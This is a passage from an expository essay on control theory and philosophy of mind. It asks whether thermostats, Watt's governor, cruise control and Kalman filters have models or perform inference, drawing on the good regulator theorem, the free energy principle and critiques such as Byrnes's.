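*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, makes the related objection that a regulator needs to model only the features that affect the outcome, and that knowing how good each outcome would be is enough. In a comment, Wentworth fully accepted this as a criticism of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" as a criticism of his own.

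Others have since relaxed his conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires decisions to be good on average rather than perfect, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face.

### Beliefs from successful regulation

These theorems leave out many devices that regulate well, including ordinary thermostats. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) aim to cover every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model.

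They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change in steps. At each step, the agent's state x determines its action, r(x). The environment, in state y, responds to this action by moving to a new state y′ and sending back a sensor reading s. The agent then moves to a new state, u(x, s).

An on-off thermostat can serve as the agent. The room warms by 1 °C per step when the switch is on and cools by 1 °C per step when it is off. The sensor then reads "low" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C, and "high" at 21 °C or above. A low reading turns the switch on, a high reading turns it off, and a middle reading leaves it unchanged.

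An observer first chooses a good set, G, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. Here G could contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. A set of combinations is forward-closed if the system never leaves it after entering. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty, forward-closed regulating set, R, that lies entirely within G.

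The thermostat has a regulating set of four combinations, which follow one another in a cycle:

on at 19 °C → on at 20 °C → off at 21 °C → off at 20 °C → on at 19 °C

The agent's beliefs come directly from this set. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when the switch is off.

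These beliefs must also change sensibly. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of a set of states B, takes action a and gets reading s. The person can then work out which states the environment might be in now:

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : for some y in B, action a leads to y′ and reading s}

The agent's next belief, ψ(u(x, s)), must include every state in update(ψ(x), r(x), s). It may also include others, which Virgo and colleagues interpret as forgetting.

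For example, if the switch is on and the room is at 19 or 20 °C, the room will next be at 20 or 21 °C. A "high" reading rules out 20 °C, leaving only 21 °C. The switch turns off, and the new belief, "20 or 21 °C", includes the correct temperature. A "middle" reading would leave only 20 °C, but the switch would stay on and the belief would still be "19 or 20 °C". The switch position therefore keeps only part of the information that the reading provided.

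### Why the theorem holds

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update properly and according to which its goal is always met. Its goal in state x is for the environment to be in φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}, the set of environment states paired with x in the good set G.

The proof matches each of the three requirements for a regulating set with a fact about beliefs. R is forward-closed when, for every (x, y) in R, the next combination, (u(x, s), y′), is also in R. By the definition of ψ, this is equivalent to the updating condition that whenever y is in ψ(x), the next state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). R is not empty exactly when some environment state satisfies the belief of at least one agent state. R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x), so that the agent always believes its goal is met.

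The proof therefore restates a fact about regulation in terms of belief, which is why it needs so few assumptions. It covers feedback, memory and sensors that show only part of the environment, all of which were problems for the 1970 theorem. It also excludes some bad regulators that counted as models before. A thermostat with a reversed heater connection soon drives the room out of the range from 19 to 21 °C and has no regulating set there, so under the theorem it has no beliefs relative to that goal.

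The drawback is that the translation adds no information about what is inside the agent. The thermostat's one-bit switch does not represent "19 or 20 °C". The observer finds those temperatures by checking which room states occur with each switch position.

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open has only one state, so its regulating set gives it only one belief, that the world is in some state where the door stays open. This belief never needs to change, because by definition the system never leaves the regulating set. The set might be very complicated, but all the complexity is in the environment and the observer's description of it.

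At the other extreme, a detective questions witnesses, looks for clues and rules out suspects. The detective's state changes with the evidence, and the detective's next step depends on that state. The theorem attributes a model to the detective as well, but this one reflects what the detective knows. Virgo and colleagues put most systems of interest between the two extremes, depending on how closely each system is intertwined with its environment. They conclude that designers need not always start by building a model, although Conant and Ashby had thought they must.

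The thermostat is near the doorstop's end of this range. It has two beliefs instead of one and switches between them when the sensor reading changes.

These beliefs also depend largely on the observer. If any temperature from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable, the four combinations above are still a regulating set, but so is a larger one. Under the larger set, the thermostat believes that the room is between 18 and 21 °C when the switch is on, and between 19 and 22 °C when it is off. The beliefs update correctly under both interpretations, and nothing in the thermostat favours either one. If an observer decided instead that the room should be as hot as possible, the thermostat with the reversed connection could count as a good regulator.

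The observer's freedom to choose an interpretation also leaves the ice cube example unresolved, since one observer can say the thermostat has a false belief about the room and another can say it has a true belief about the metal strip. Like Dennett, Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, even though the observer chooses the interpretation.

### Being a model and having one

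Virgo and colleagues borrow the distinction between being a model and having one from the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. A system is a model if its changes mirror those of something else, as the 24-hour oscillator mirrors the daily weather cycle. A system has a model if its states encode beliefs about something else and change in the way those beliefs should change.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect the two. They start with a controller that is a model in the control-theory sense, and interpret each of its states as a belief that the outside world is in one of the states that match it. For the integral thermostat with the room steady at 20 °C, they would interpret the state z = 1.5 as the belief that it is 5 °C outside, provided that the heater and insulation are unchanged. They prove that such beliefs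 always update consistently, so in this sense anything that is a model of this kind also has a model of the outside world.

However, these beliefs are unusually simple, because new observations never affect them. The internal model principle describes a controller that is already on target and receiving no error signal, so any change in its beliefs comes from its own internal dynamics. The principle does not describe the earlier period, when z is still climbing to 1.5 and the integral thermostat is adjusting to the amount of heat the room needs.

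The on-off thermostat is the opposite case. It has beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' sense, and they change with the sensor reading. But it is not a model of the room in the mirroring sense, because the switch can be either on or off when the room is at 20 °C. So a system can have a model without being one, at least if having an attributed belief counts as having a model. Virgo and colleagues admit that because their models depend on an observer, someone could also classify them as cases of being a model.

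Baltieri and colleagues also question two assumptions behind the principle. The first is that a controller on target runs by itself. This fails for a controller that tolerates small errors in a noisy environment, because it must keep responding to the noise to keep the errors small. The second is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They find this hard to justify in practice. An on-off thermostat violates it even in constant weather, because the room and the switch keep cycling. Without the second assumption, the controller is a model of the whole system, including itself, but not of the environment alone.

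*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats being a model and having one as ends of a range, with some models partly built into a system's body or its habits of response. It argues that the most important predictions are about the consequences of action, because organisms need these to reach their goals. This standard is hard for a thermostat to meet. The integral thermostat can keep supplying the right heat without its sensor, but it cannot predict what would happen if it supplied less.

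### Can anyone measure how trivial a model is?

If even a doorstop has a model, the useful question is how much of a model a system has. Virgo and colleagues suggest that researchers could score different interpretations numerically but do not propose a score.

One candidate measure is the information that the agent's state carries about the environment. The doorstop scores zero, because it has only one state. If the outside temperature is equally likely to be any of 16 whole degrees, and the integral thermostat settles at a different value of z for each, its stored value carries four bits. But the bicycle spring also scores very well, since its length reveals the height of the terrain. The measure also doesn't account for how well the agent uses the information, so a controller that always does the opposite of what it should may score as high as one that is always right.

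*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) therefore ties the measure to a task. In its example, a fair coin in effect decides which of two responses is correct, and the agent can learn the answer only through its sensor. No fixed response is right more than half the time, so an agent that does better must pass information from its sensor through its memory to its action. If the challenge is predictable, or one response always works, an agent can succeed without passing this information, as a doorstop does.

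*The Algorithmic Regulator* instead measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given sequence or describe a given system. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. The evidence comes from comparing the world's output with the regulator on and off. If the output takes at least 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 100 with it on, the gap is 900 bits. Ruffini, the paper's author, proves that each bit by which the information shared between world and regulator falls short of the gap roughly halves an upper limit on the probability of that pairing.

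That probability depends on the assumption that simpler programs are more likely. Suppose a simple brake stops a dial that would otherwise jump about unpredictably. The gap is enormous, but the brake contains too little information to share much with anything. The theorem makes such a pair improbable, but people build brakes all the time. Researchers would also have to rely on estimates in practice, because no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case.

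Tampering tests, such as resetting z or cutting off the sensor, are cruder but more informative about thermostats. They show whether a stored value affects what the system does and whether it remains useful without new readings. They still don't give a single scale from inert objects to human reasoners, and it isn't obvious that one exists. A system might store a great deal and still be unable to compare possible actions, which another system might do well with a very small model.

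### Is an attributed model enough for a mind?

The theorem for embodied agents makes it hard to treat having a model as the mark of a mind. Every good regulator has a model in the theorem's sense, so anyone who thinks a model is enough for a mind has to attribute minds to doorstops, which, unlike thermostats, don't correct errors. Someone who believes that minds come in degrees could say that a trivial model makes for a trivial mind, but they would need a way to measure how trivial a model is, and nobody has one yet.

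Most follow-up work has not tried to settle this. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the theorem to abstract observers made of networks and accepts that the model is an outside observer's interpretation. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that genuine agency requires a model that anticipates events, actively causes behaviour and is grounded in the system's own metabolism, none of which follows from a regulator merely having a model.

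The appeal to metabolism could remove one of the observer's choices. Virgo and colleagues mention that the good set could be defined as all the states in which the system still exists. A thermostat's existence does not depend on keeping the room at 20 °C, so that goal would still belong to its owner. A bacterium that uses integral control to find food would have a goal of its own, since it dies if it fails. But having its own goal would not make its model any richer, because what it stores could be as simple as the thermostat's 1.5.

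## The steam-engine governor and cruise control: is error correction already inference?

The theorem for embodied agents lets an observer attribute beliefs to any good regulator, but those beliefs may be only the observer's way of describing it. Supporters of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle go further and claim that correcting errors is itself a kind of inference. Philosophers had already argued over a similar question in the 1990s, using the steam-engine governor as their example.

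### Two balls on a spindle

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows down when the load rises. To correct this, James Watt borrowed a device from windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms close the valve a little and falling arms open it.

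The governor does not hold the engine at exactly one speed. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine turns more slowly. In the standard simplified equations, 10 per cent more load slows the engine by about 5 per cent. The thermostat that settled at 18.6 °C instead of 20 °C had the same fault.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to attack the view, then dominant in cognitive science, that thinking is computation with representations. By a representation he meant a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards that thing. He thought minds might work more like governors than like digital computers, though he did not think the governor was a mind.

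For contrast, he described how a programmer might solve Watt's problem. A computer would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Each step uses a number that stands for something in the engine. Watt's governor uses no steps or numbers, because its arms and valve move continuously as the speed changes.

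Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, agreed that the governor does not calculate but thought it does represent, with the angle of its arms standing in for the engine's speed. Van Gelder had given several reasons for calling this idea misleading, and Bechtel answered them one by one.

Van Gelder pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word is unnecessary because these explanations already treat the arms as representations. Watt added the arms because a flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly. The arms turn the speed into an angle, and a linkage moves the valve according to that angle.

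Van Gelder also denied that the angle reliably matches the speed. When the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms take time to rise, and until they do, the valve responds to an out-of-date angle. But representations can be out of date or wrong. Bechtel borrowed an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation detector at a site that never has a leak, so that all its alarms are false. The alarms still represent leaks, because the detector's purpose is to detect them. Bechtel therefore relied less on the correlation between angle and speed than on the valve's use of the angle as a guide to the speed.

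Van Gelder put most weight on the fact that the engine's speed determines the angle of the governor's arms while the angle, through the valve, determines the speed. He thought this relationship too subtle to be described as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel saw no conflict between mutual influence and representation, and an everyday case supports him. A driver who slows down after looking at the speedometer changes its reading, but the needle still represents the car's speed.

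Bechtel has the stronger argument, but it supports only a modest conclusion. By his standard, the bent strip in a thermostat also represents the temperature of the room. The governor also has its own version of the ice cube problem. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms drop and the engine races. The arms still match the spindle's speed, so they misrepresent the engine's speed only by the standard that Watt set.

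Bechtel described such representations as very low-level and left open whether tasks such as long-range planning need a higher kind. The arms also fall when the spindle stops turning, so their angle is less independent of its input than the stored value z in the integral thermostat, which kept the heat at the right level after a fault cut off the error signal.

Neither Bechtel's view nor van Gelder's distinguishes governors from things that think. If Bechtel is right, representation is too common to mark out minds, and if van Gelder is right, a system might think without representing anything.

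### Free energy and two ways to lower it

The free energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing must stay within a small range of states to survive, as a fish must stay in water. The theory measures how unusual a sensory reading s is by its surprise, −ln p(s), where p(s) is its probability under the creature's generative model. A fish's model gives dry air a very low probability, so being in air is very surprising. Keeping the average surprise low keeps the entropy of the readings low, which is close to what Conant and Ashby required of a good regulator.

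Calculating p(s) exactly usually takes too long, because it means adding up the probabilities of every hidden cause that could have produced the reading. The theory therefore uses a substitute, free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the creature's working beliefs about the hidden causes are from the exact posterior. Since D is never negative, F is never lower than the surprise, so reducing F reduces an upper limit on surprise. F is easier to calculate than either of its parts because it depends only on the working beliefs and the generative model.

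If every uncertainty follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), free energy becomes a sum of squared errors. For a single temperature, leaving out a constant, it is:

F = ½[πₛ(s − μ)² + πₚ(μ − η)² − ln(πₛπₚ)]

In this formula, s is the sensor's reading, μ is the estimate of the true temperature, and η is the temperature expected before the reading. πₛ is the confidence in the sensor and πₚ is the confidence in the prior expectation. Each is expressed as a precision, which is 1 divided by a variance.

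Suppose a heating controller has an expected room temperature of 20 °C, with a variance of 1, and its sensor, with a variance of 4, reads 22 °C. The precisions are 1 for the expectation and ¼ for the sensor, and they stay fixed here, so the logarithm can be ignored. An estimate of 20 °C gives F = 0.5, because it differs from the reading. An estimate of 22 °C gives F = 2, because it differs from the expectation, which has the higher precision. F is lowest, at 0.4, for an estimate of 20.4 °C, which is also the most probable temperature given the expectation and the reading.

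A controller that can act can also lower F by cooling the room until the sensor reads 20 °C, which makes both errors zero. According to the theory of active inference, perception lowers F by changing the estimate to fit the sensor reading, while action lowers it by changing the world so that the reading moves toward the estimate.

The precisions determine whether the error is reduced mainly by changing the estimate or by changing the room's temperature. If the prior precision is 100 instead of 1, the best estimate after a reading of 22 °C is about 20.005 °C. The estimate hardly moves, so almost all the remaining error is between the estimate and the sensor reading, and only cooling the room can remove it. In active inference, a set point is therefore an expectation that evidence can barely change.

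### Cruise control as inference

More than 90 per cent of industrial controllers are of a type called PID, or a simpler version of it. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the gap between the target and the reading, the controller's output is:

u = kₚe + kᵢ∫e dt + k_d(de/dt)

The proportional term responds to the present error and the integral term to the accumulated error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps damp oscillations. The three constants, called gains, set the strength of each response. The integral thermostat had the first two terms, with gains of 1 and 0.25.

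Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived this formula from free energy, taking a car's cruise control as their example. They gave the controller a very simple generative model. It assumes that the speedometer shows the true speed plus some noise, and that the true speed, x, moves towards the target, η, by itself:

dx/dt = −α(x − η) + noise

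The model treats the car's acceleration and the rate at which that acceleration changes in the same way. The speed, the acceleration and its rate of change each have a sensory precision, written π₀, π₁ and π₂.

Baltieri and Buckley then made α enormous (100,000 in their simulations) and gave the sensors little weight compared with the assumption that the car moves towards its target. The model now describes a car that reaches its target speed almost instantly. The estimate of the speed therefore settles at the target whatever the speedometer shows, and the controller can reduce free energy only by acting. They also assumed that pressing the throttle raises all three measured quantities by the same amount. For a constant target, changing the action in the direction that lowers F gives:

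da/dt = π₀e + π₁(de/dt) + π₂(d²e/dt²)

Adding up both sides over time gives a = π₁e + π₀∫e dt + π₂(de/dt), which is the PID formula with precisions as its gains. The integral gain is the confidence in the measured speed, the proportional gain is the confidence in the measured acceleration, and the derivative gain is the confidence in the measurement of how the acceleration changes. Precision is the inverse of variance, so, leaving units aside, the integral thermostat's gain of 0.25 corresponds to an assumed variance of 4 for its thermometer.

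The derivation is correct, but the generative model is false, because no car returns to its target speed by itself and a push on the throttle does not change speed and acceleration equally. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledged the inconsistency about the throttle, and replied that a model need not describe a system perfectly to control it. They are right about control, but the inference is peculiar because its conclusion never depends on the evidence, and the "estimate" is the target speed whether the speedometer reads 5 or 15 km/h.

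In the test, a simulated car climbed a constant 4° slope with noisy readings and a target speed of 10 km/h. This version of the controller used only the proportional and integral terms. After 150 seconds a new force, such as a sudden wind, began to push on the car. The generative model did not include this force, but the car soon returned to its target speed. Integral control does this under any description, so the run shows only that the translation into inference works.

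Other runs made more use of the theory. Engineers often want a controller to respond quickly to a gust but gently when a driver chooses a new speed, and with ordinary PID gains it is hard to adjust one response without affecting the other. In the free-energy version, the precision of the assumed dynamics adjusts the response to a new speed separately. When the target dropped from 13 to 10 km/h, high precision made the car slow almost at once and low precision made it slow gradually, while its response to an outside force stayed the same.

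Baltieri and Buckley also let the controller adjust its own gains. Their rule raises a precision when the squared errors are smaller than that precision implies, and lowers it when they are larger. They simulated 20 cars with different starting gains, first keeping the gains fixed and then letting them adapt from 30 seconds until the disturbance at 150 seconds. With adaptation, the cars built up less error on the way back to the target, and all 20 ended up with about the same amount. But their speed varied more in normal driving, because higher gains make the controller respond more to noise in its readings.

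The adaptation had stopped by the time the wind arrived. The rule measures errors from the target speed, so it cannot distinguish a noisy speedometer from a real gust. If it had kept running, it would have treated a long gust as noise and begun to lower the controller's gains just when they were needed. Baltieri and Buckley suggested that further assumptions about how quickly each kind of disturbance changes could resolve the conflict, but left this for future work.

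### A flywheel's confidence

The same method works on Watt's governor. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, treated the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms and acts on the engine to keep that angle at a preferred value. Its generative model has the same form as the cruise controller's. The arms' angle reflects a hidden state of the engine plus noise, and the hidden state quickly settles at the preferred angle, ψ₀. Reducing free energy then gives:

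da/dt = −c·πₛ(ψ − ψ₀)

Here ψ is the actual angle, πₛ is the precision of the governor's "observations", and c is the assumed effect of an action on the angle. In the textbook equation for an engine close to its steady speed, the speed changes at a rate of −sin(ψ₀)(k/I)(ψ − ψ₀), where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's driving force. The two equations match if c is sin(ψ₀) and πₛ is k/I, so Baltieri and colleagues chose those values.

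It follows that a governor on an engine with a heavier flywheel has less confidence in its observations, though anyone examining the engine would find only a heavy wheel that changes speed slowly. The choice of agent is also optional, since, as Baltieri and colleagues point out, one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) drew a sceptical conclusion from their derivation. They argued that it would be a "category mistake" to look inside a governor for its generative model, because the noise terms and the enormous parameter α come from the person describing the machine. They compared it to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron, works out the force and then applies it. They still thought active inference was useful as a mathematical language that connects results from control theory, psychology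 and biology. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) defends a similar view of the free energy principle as a whole, arguing that its models are tools for scientists and not something organisms use.

None of this refutes Bechtel. Whether the angle of the arms stands for the speed is a question about a physical part of the governor, and the valve does respond to that angle. The generative model adds a prior, a noise level and a rate of return to equilibrium, none of which has its own corresponding part in the governor. Baltieri and colleagues could have got the same motion from different values of c and πₛ with the same product.

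### A controller that keeps track of its uncertainty

In other controllers, confidence is easy to find. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, now called the Kalman filter. It stores an estimate together with a variance, which says how uncertain the estimate is. Each new reading moves the estimate part of the way towards it, and the fraction it moves is the Kalman gain:

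gain = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + variance of the reading)

The heating controller from the free-energy example can use this method. Its estimate is 20 °C with a variance of 1, and the reading is 22 °C with a variance of 4. The gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way to the reading, to 20.4 °C. Multiplying the estimate's variance by 1 minus the gain lowers it to 0.8, which means the new estimate is slightly more certain.

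A simpler device could store only the estimate and always move it a fifth of the way towards the reading. After one reading the two devices agree. The table shows what each does in three situations if the next reading is also 22 °C.

| What happens before the next reading | Kalman gain | Kalman estimate | Fixed-gain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.17 | 20.7 °C | 20.7 °C |
| The sensor fails for hours and the variance grows to 4 | 0.50 | 21.2 °C | 20.7 °C |
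| A better sensor, with a variance of 1, replaces the old one | 0.44 | 21.1 °C | 20.7 °C |

The error is 1.6 °C in every row, but the Kalman filter makes a larger correction when its estimate is less certain or the sensor is more reliable. The fixed-gain device cannot do this because it stores nothing about its uncertainty. Calling its gain of 0.2 a "confidence" would only rename a constant, since the gain stays the same even after hours without a reading.

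A tracked uncertainty is therefore a stronger sign of inference than a fixed gain. It is a separate quantity in the controller, so an engineer can change it and watch the effect. Raising the stored variance from 0.8 to 4, without changing the estimate, makes the next response three times as strong. Changing the governor's "confidence", by contrast, means fitting a different flywheel. Describing the controller that tracks uncertainty in terms of inference also predicts how it will behave after a sensor fails or improves, which its response to a single error does not reveal.

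The difference can disappear in steady conditions. Suppose the room's temperature can drift enough between readings to add 0.2 to the variance. The variance then rises from 0.8 back to 1 before each reading, so the gain is always 0.2 and the Kalman filter does exactly what the cheap device does. Engineers often calculate the steady gain in advance and build it in. The engineer has then worked out how much to trust the sensor, and the device only applies the result.

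A Kalman filter can also assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the low readings pull the estimate down. In the simplest version, which allows for no drift, the estimate's variance still shrinks with every reading, because the filter's model treats sensor errors as random and averaging out. The filter could detect the problem only if its model included other kinds of sensor error.

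A filter only estimates, so engineers combine it with a rule for acting on the estimate. With a set point of 20 °C, the controller would respond to its estimate of 20.4 °C by cooling gently, while an ordinary thermostat would respond to the full 2 °C of apparent error. *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2020) compares this standard design with active inference. The standard design calculates its gains from the tracked variance and the known noise. Active inference, in its usual form for such problems, does not calculate these gains explicitly and often uses fixed learning rates instead.

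The two designs also differ in where they put the target. The standard controller is designed to estimate the true temperature without bias and stores the set point separately, so it can register that the room is at 20.4 °C when it should be at 20 °C. Active inference puts the target in the generative model, which deliberately pulls the estimate towards it, and the resulting control resembles integral control. In the cruise controller, the pull was so strong that the estimate equalled the target. Such a device cannot represent that it is missing its target, even though it acts to close the gap.

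### Does the redescription explain anything?

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicts its sensory input and may do something like Bayesian inference. This is a claim about a particular organ, and it could be false. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies the brain with a view to AI safety, objects to the free energy principle as an account of anything that keeps itself going. He calls it a tautology, and says that Friston agrees. Tautologies can be useful, as mathematical theorems are, but Byrnes had not yet found that this one made anything about the brain easier to understand.

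He tested the principle on a thermostat. Active inference can describe a thermostat as "predicting" that the room will stay at a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. He then asked what happens if the thermostat's spring is a bit sticky, if the heater can start only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater, which runs either when both call for heat or when at least one does.

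Someone who thinks in terms of feedback can quickly work out how changes to a thermostat system affect the room. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. With two thermostats in the same room, the lower set point controls the temperature if both have to switch on for the heater to run, and the higher one does if either is enough. A heater that can start only once an hour may let the room get very cold in between. Byrnes doubted that anyone, including people who write papers on active inference, would work these answers out by asking what the thermostat predicts.

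*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) objects that the principle isn't meant to compete with control theory. Engineers design thermostats part by part, but brains grow and large neural networks are trained, so the engineer's methods may not be enough to understand them. A general theory would give people a common vocabulary for agents whose workings they don't know in advance. This may be so, but the argument doesn't cover thermostats, whose workings engineers already know. The principle can describe a thermostat correctly and still be the wrong tool for understanding it.

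The reply also cites an experiment of the kind Byrnes had asked for. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons in a dish to a simulation of the game Pong, and designed the feedback using ideas from the free energy principle. The neurons' play appeared to improve within five minutes. The principle seems to have led to a good experiment, but the feedback for a miss was an unpredictable burst of stimulation, and a similar design could have come from Ashby's homeostat, which also keeps changing its connections until a disturbance stops. The reply acknowledges that the result could be explained without the principle.

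A commenter on Byrnes's post parodied his argument by applying it to Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion. Hamiltonian mechanics is also close to a tautology, covers both atoms and stars, and makes simple problems look stranger than they are, but physicists would be foolish to give it up. Byrnes answered that anyone who tried to do physics without it would keep encountering it, and that he had not found this to be true of the free energy principle. He added that no one would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", because that depends on facts about stars. In the same way, the free energy principle cannot imply that an organism learns a model of its surroundings, because it would also apply to a very simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which would have nothing to learn.

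Another commenter gave what may be the best defence of the principle, that its purpose is to define "agent" and "belief" precisely enough to show how a physical system could have beliefs at all. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set, and only discovered that this leads to contradictions when they tried to state it exactly. The everyday idea of belief might have similar problems. Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition that counted people as agents but not rocks or flames, though he doubted that the principle would produce one. His doubt has some grounds, since a third commenter, defending the theory, said that under the principle a rock's temperature is its inference about the temperature outside.

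Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer the related charge that the free energy principle mistakes a scientist's model for a part of the system. They present the principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, in which scientists model physical systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings. Used with care, the principle need not claim that there are equations inside the system. This protects it from the charge but weakens the claim that regulation is inference. If a governor infers only in the sense that scientists can describe it that way, calling its behaviour inference adds nothing to what we already know about it from its equations of motion.

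Byrnes draws the line between implicit and explicit prediction. An explicit prediction is a signal produced now and optimised to match another signal that will arrive later, such as a computer's weather forecast. According to the reply, he never defines the distinction, but this definition is clear enough to use. The thermostat and the governor produce no such signal. A Kalman filter does, on a very small scale, because it computes a predicted value before each reading, and its gain is chosen to minimise the expected error.

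Byrnes later added that people can want something without expecting it, and the reverse. Someone in a house with a broken boiler may want the room to be at 20 °C but fully expect it to reach only 12 °C. The Kalman-based controller can be in a similar state because it stores its estimate and set point separately, but the free-energy cruise controller cannot. Richer versions of active inference could. The reply to Byrnes concedes that the free energy principle alone concerns only beliefs about the present, and that active inference must add beliefs about the future to become a theory of agents. A controller with such beliefs could compare the likely results of different actions before acting.

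## Body temperature regulated three ways: reflex, anticipation and planning

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) argue that cognition begins with the ability to compare actions before taking any of them. They describe three versions of an imaginary single-celled creature, loosely modelled on *E. coli*. All three stay alive by keeping free energy low, but each has a richer generative model than the one before.

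Their creature mainly looks for food. The same designs can also keep a body warm, and they are easier to compare with thermostats when used that way. Suppose the creature lives in a pond where some patches are warmer than others and the whole pond cools at night.

### Warmer or colder than a moment ago

The simplest creature has one fixed expectation, that it will be in warm water. Its error is the gap between this expectation and its latest reading. If the error is smaller than it was a moment ago, the creature keeps swimming in the same direction. If the error is larger, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Over time it drifts towards warmth, because it swims for longer when the water is getting warmer.

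This creature represents only whether conditions are improving, and that is the only uncertainty it can resolve. Corcoran and colleagues point out that this ignorance can be efficient. If several kinds of food are equally nourishing, a creature can do without the extra machinery needed to tell them apart.

But the creature is easily misled. If its readings are 20.0, 20.4 and then 20.3 °C, it tumbles at the third, even if the drop is only sensor noise, because unlike a Kalman filter it doesn't track how reliable its readings are. It also doesn't remember places, so it can't return to a warm patch it left an hour ago. Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present" and compare it to Ashby's homeostat, which also responds to trouble with a random change.

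An even simpler hypothetical creature never moves and only adjusts its internal chemistry. When food becomes scarce, it keeps slowing its metabolism until it starves. In a cooling pond, it would slow down until it froze. It could survive only where conditions never changed.

### Getting ready for the night

The second creature has a roughly 24-hour internal clock and a slower level of processing that tracks how its readings change over time. In Corcoran and colleagues' story, the water thickens as it cools, so swimming at night takes more energy. At first the creature treats the extra effort as a sign that it is going the wrong way, and tumbles more often. Eventually it associates one phase of its clock with harder swimming in every direction, and saves the activities that use the most energy for the warm hours.

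Homeostasis in the older sense corrects errors that have already occurred, as when an overheated body sweats. Allostasis, a term that Sterling and Eyer introduced in 1988, uses predictions to act before a disturbance. In *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, Stephan and colleagues (2016) give the example of strong sunlight, which heats the body immediately and dehydrates it later. An animal that can predict the dehydration can act before it happens.

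In this account, a set point is an expectation about the body that higher levels of the brain can change. Human body temperature follows a daily cycle because the expected temperature follows the same cycle, so the dip at night is not a failure of regulation. A heating controller that learns how early to start the boiler on winter mornings works in a similar way.

The second creature vaguely represents a slow, regular cause behind its fast-changing readings. In the original story it has no temperature sensor and infers only that something outside it comes and goes once a day. This lets it distinguish a lasting pattern from a passing disturbance. On an unusually cold morning it still becomes active at the normal time, which wastes some energy that day but works well on average.

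The same persistence causes trouble when the pattern changes. If someone moved the creature from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would keep preparing for the wrong conditions until its slower level adjusted. Travellers with jet lag have this problem. The creature cannot speed up the adjustment by running a test, because its model predicts what will happen but not what would happen if the creature acted differently.

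### Comparing nights that have not happened

The third creature can simulate what its senses would register if it took a particular action under particular conditions. A model that can represent what would happen in unrealised situations has counterfactual, or temporal, depth. In Corcoran and colleagues' example, strong sunlight may dry up the creature's food. The creature simulates tumbling in a sunny world and in a shady one, finds tumbling riskier in the sunny world, and works out which world is more like its actual surroundings.

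Ordinary free energy is no help with this comparison. It measures how well a model fits a reading that has already arrived, and an action that the creature hasn't taken has produced no readings. The creature has to predict them, which requires a model of how each action would change the world. It can then give each plan, π, a score called expected free energy:

G(π) = Σₛ Q(s|π) log₂[Q(s|π)/P(s)] + Σₓ Q(x|π) H(s|x)

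Here s is a future reading and x is a hidden state of the world or the body. Q gives the probabilities the creature predicts if it follows the plan, and P(s) gives the probabilities it prefers. H(s|x) is the entropy of the readings when the hidden state is x. The first sum, called risk, measures how far the predicted readings are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, measures how uncertain the readings would be even if the hidden state were known. The best plan has the lowest total.

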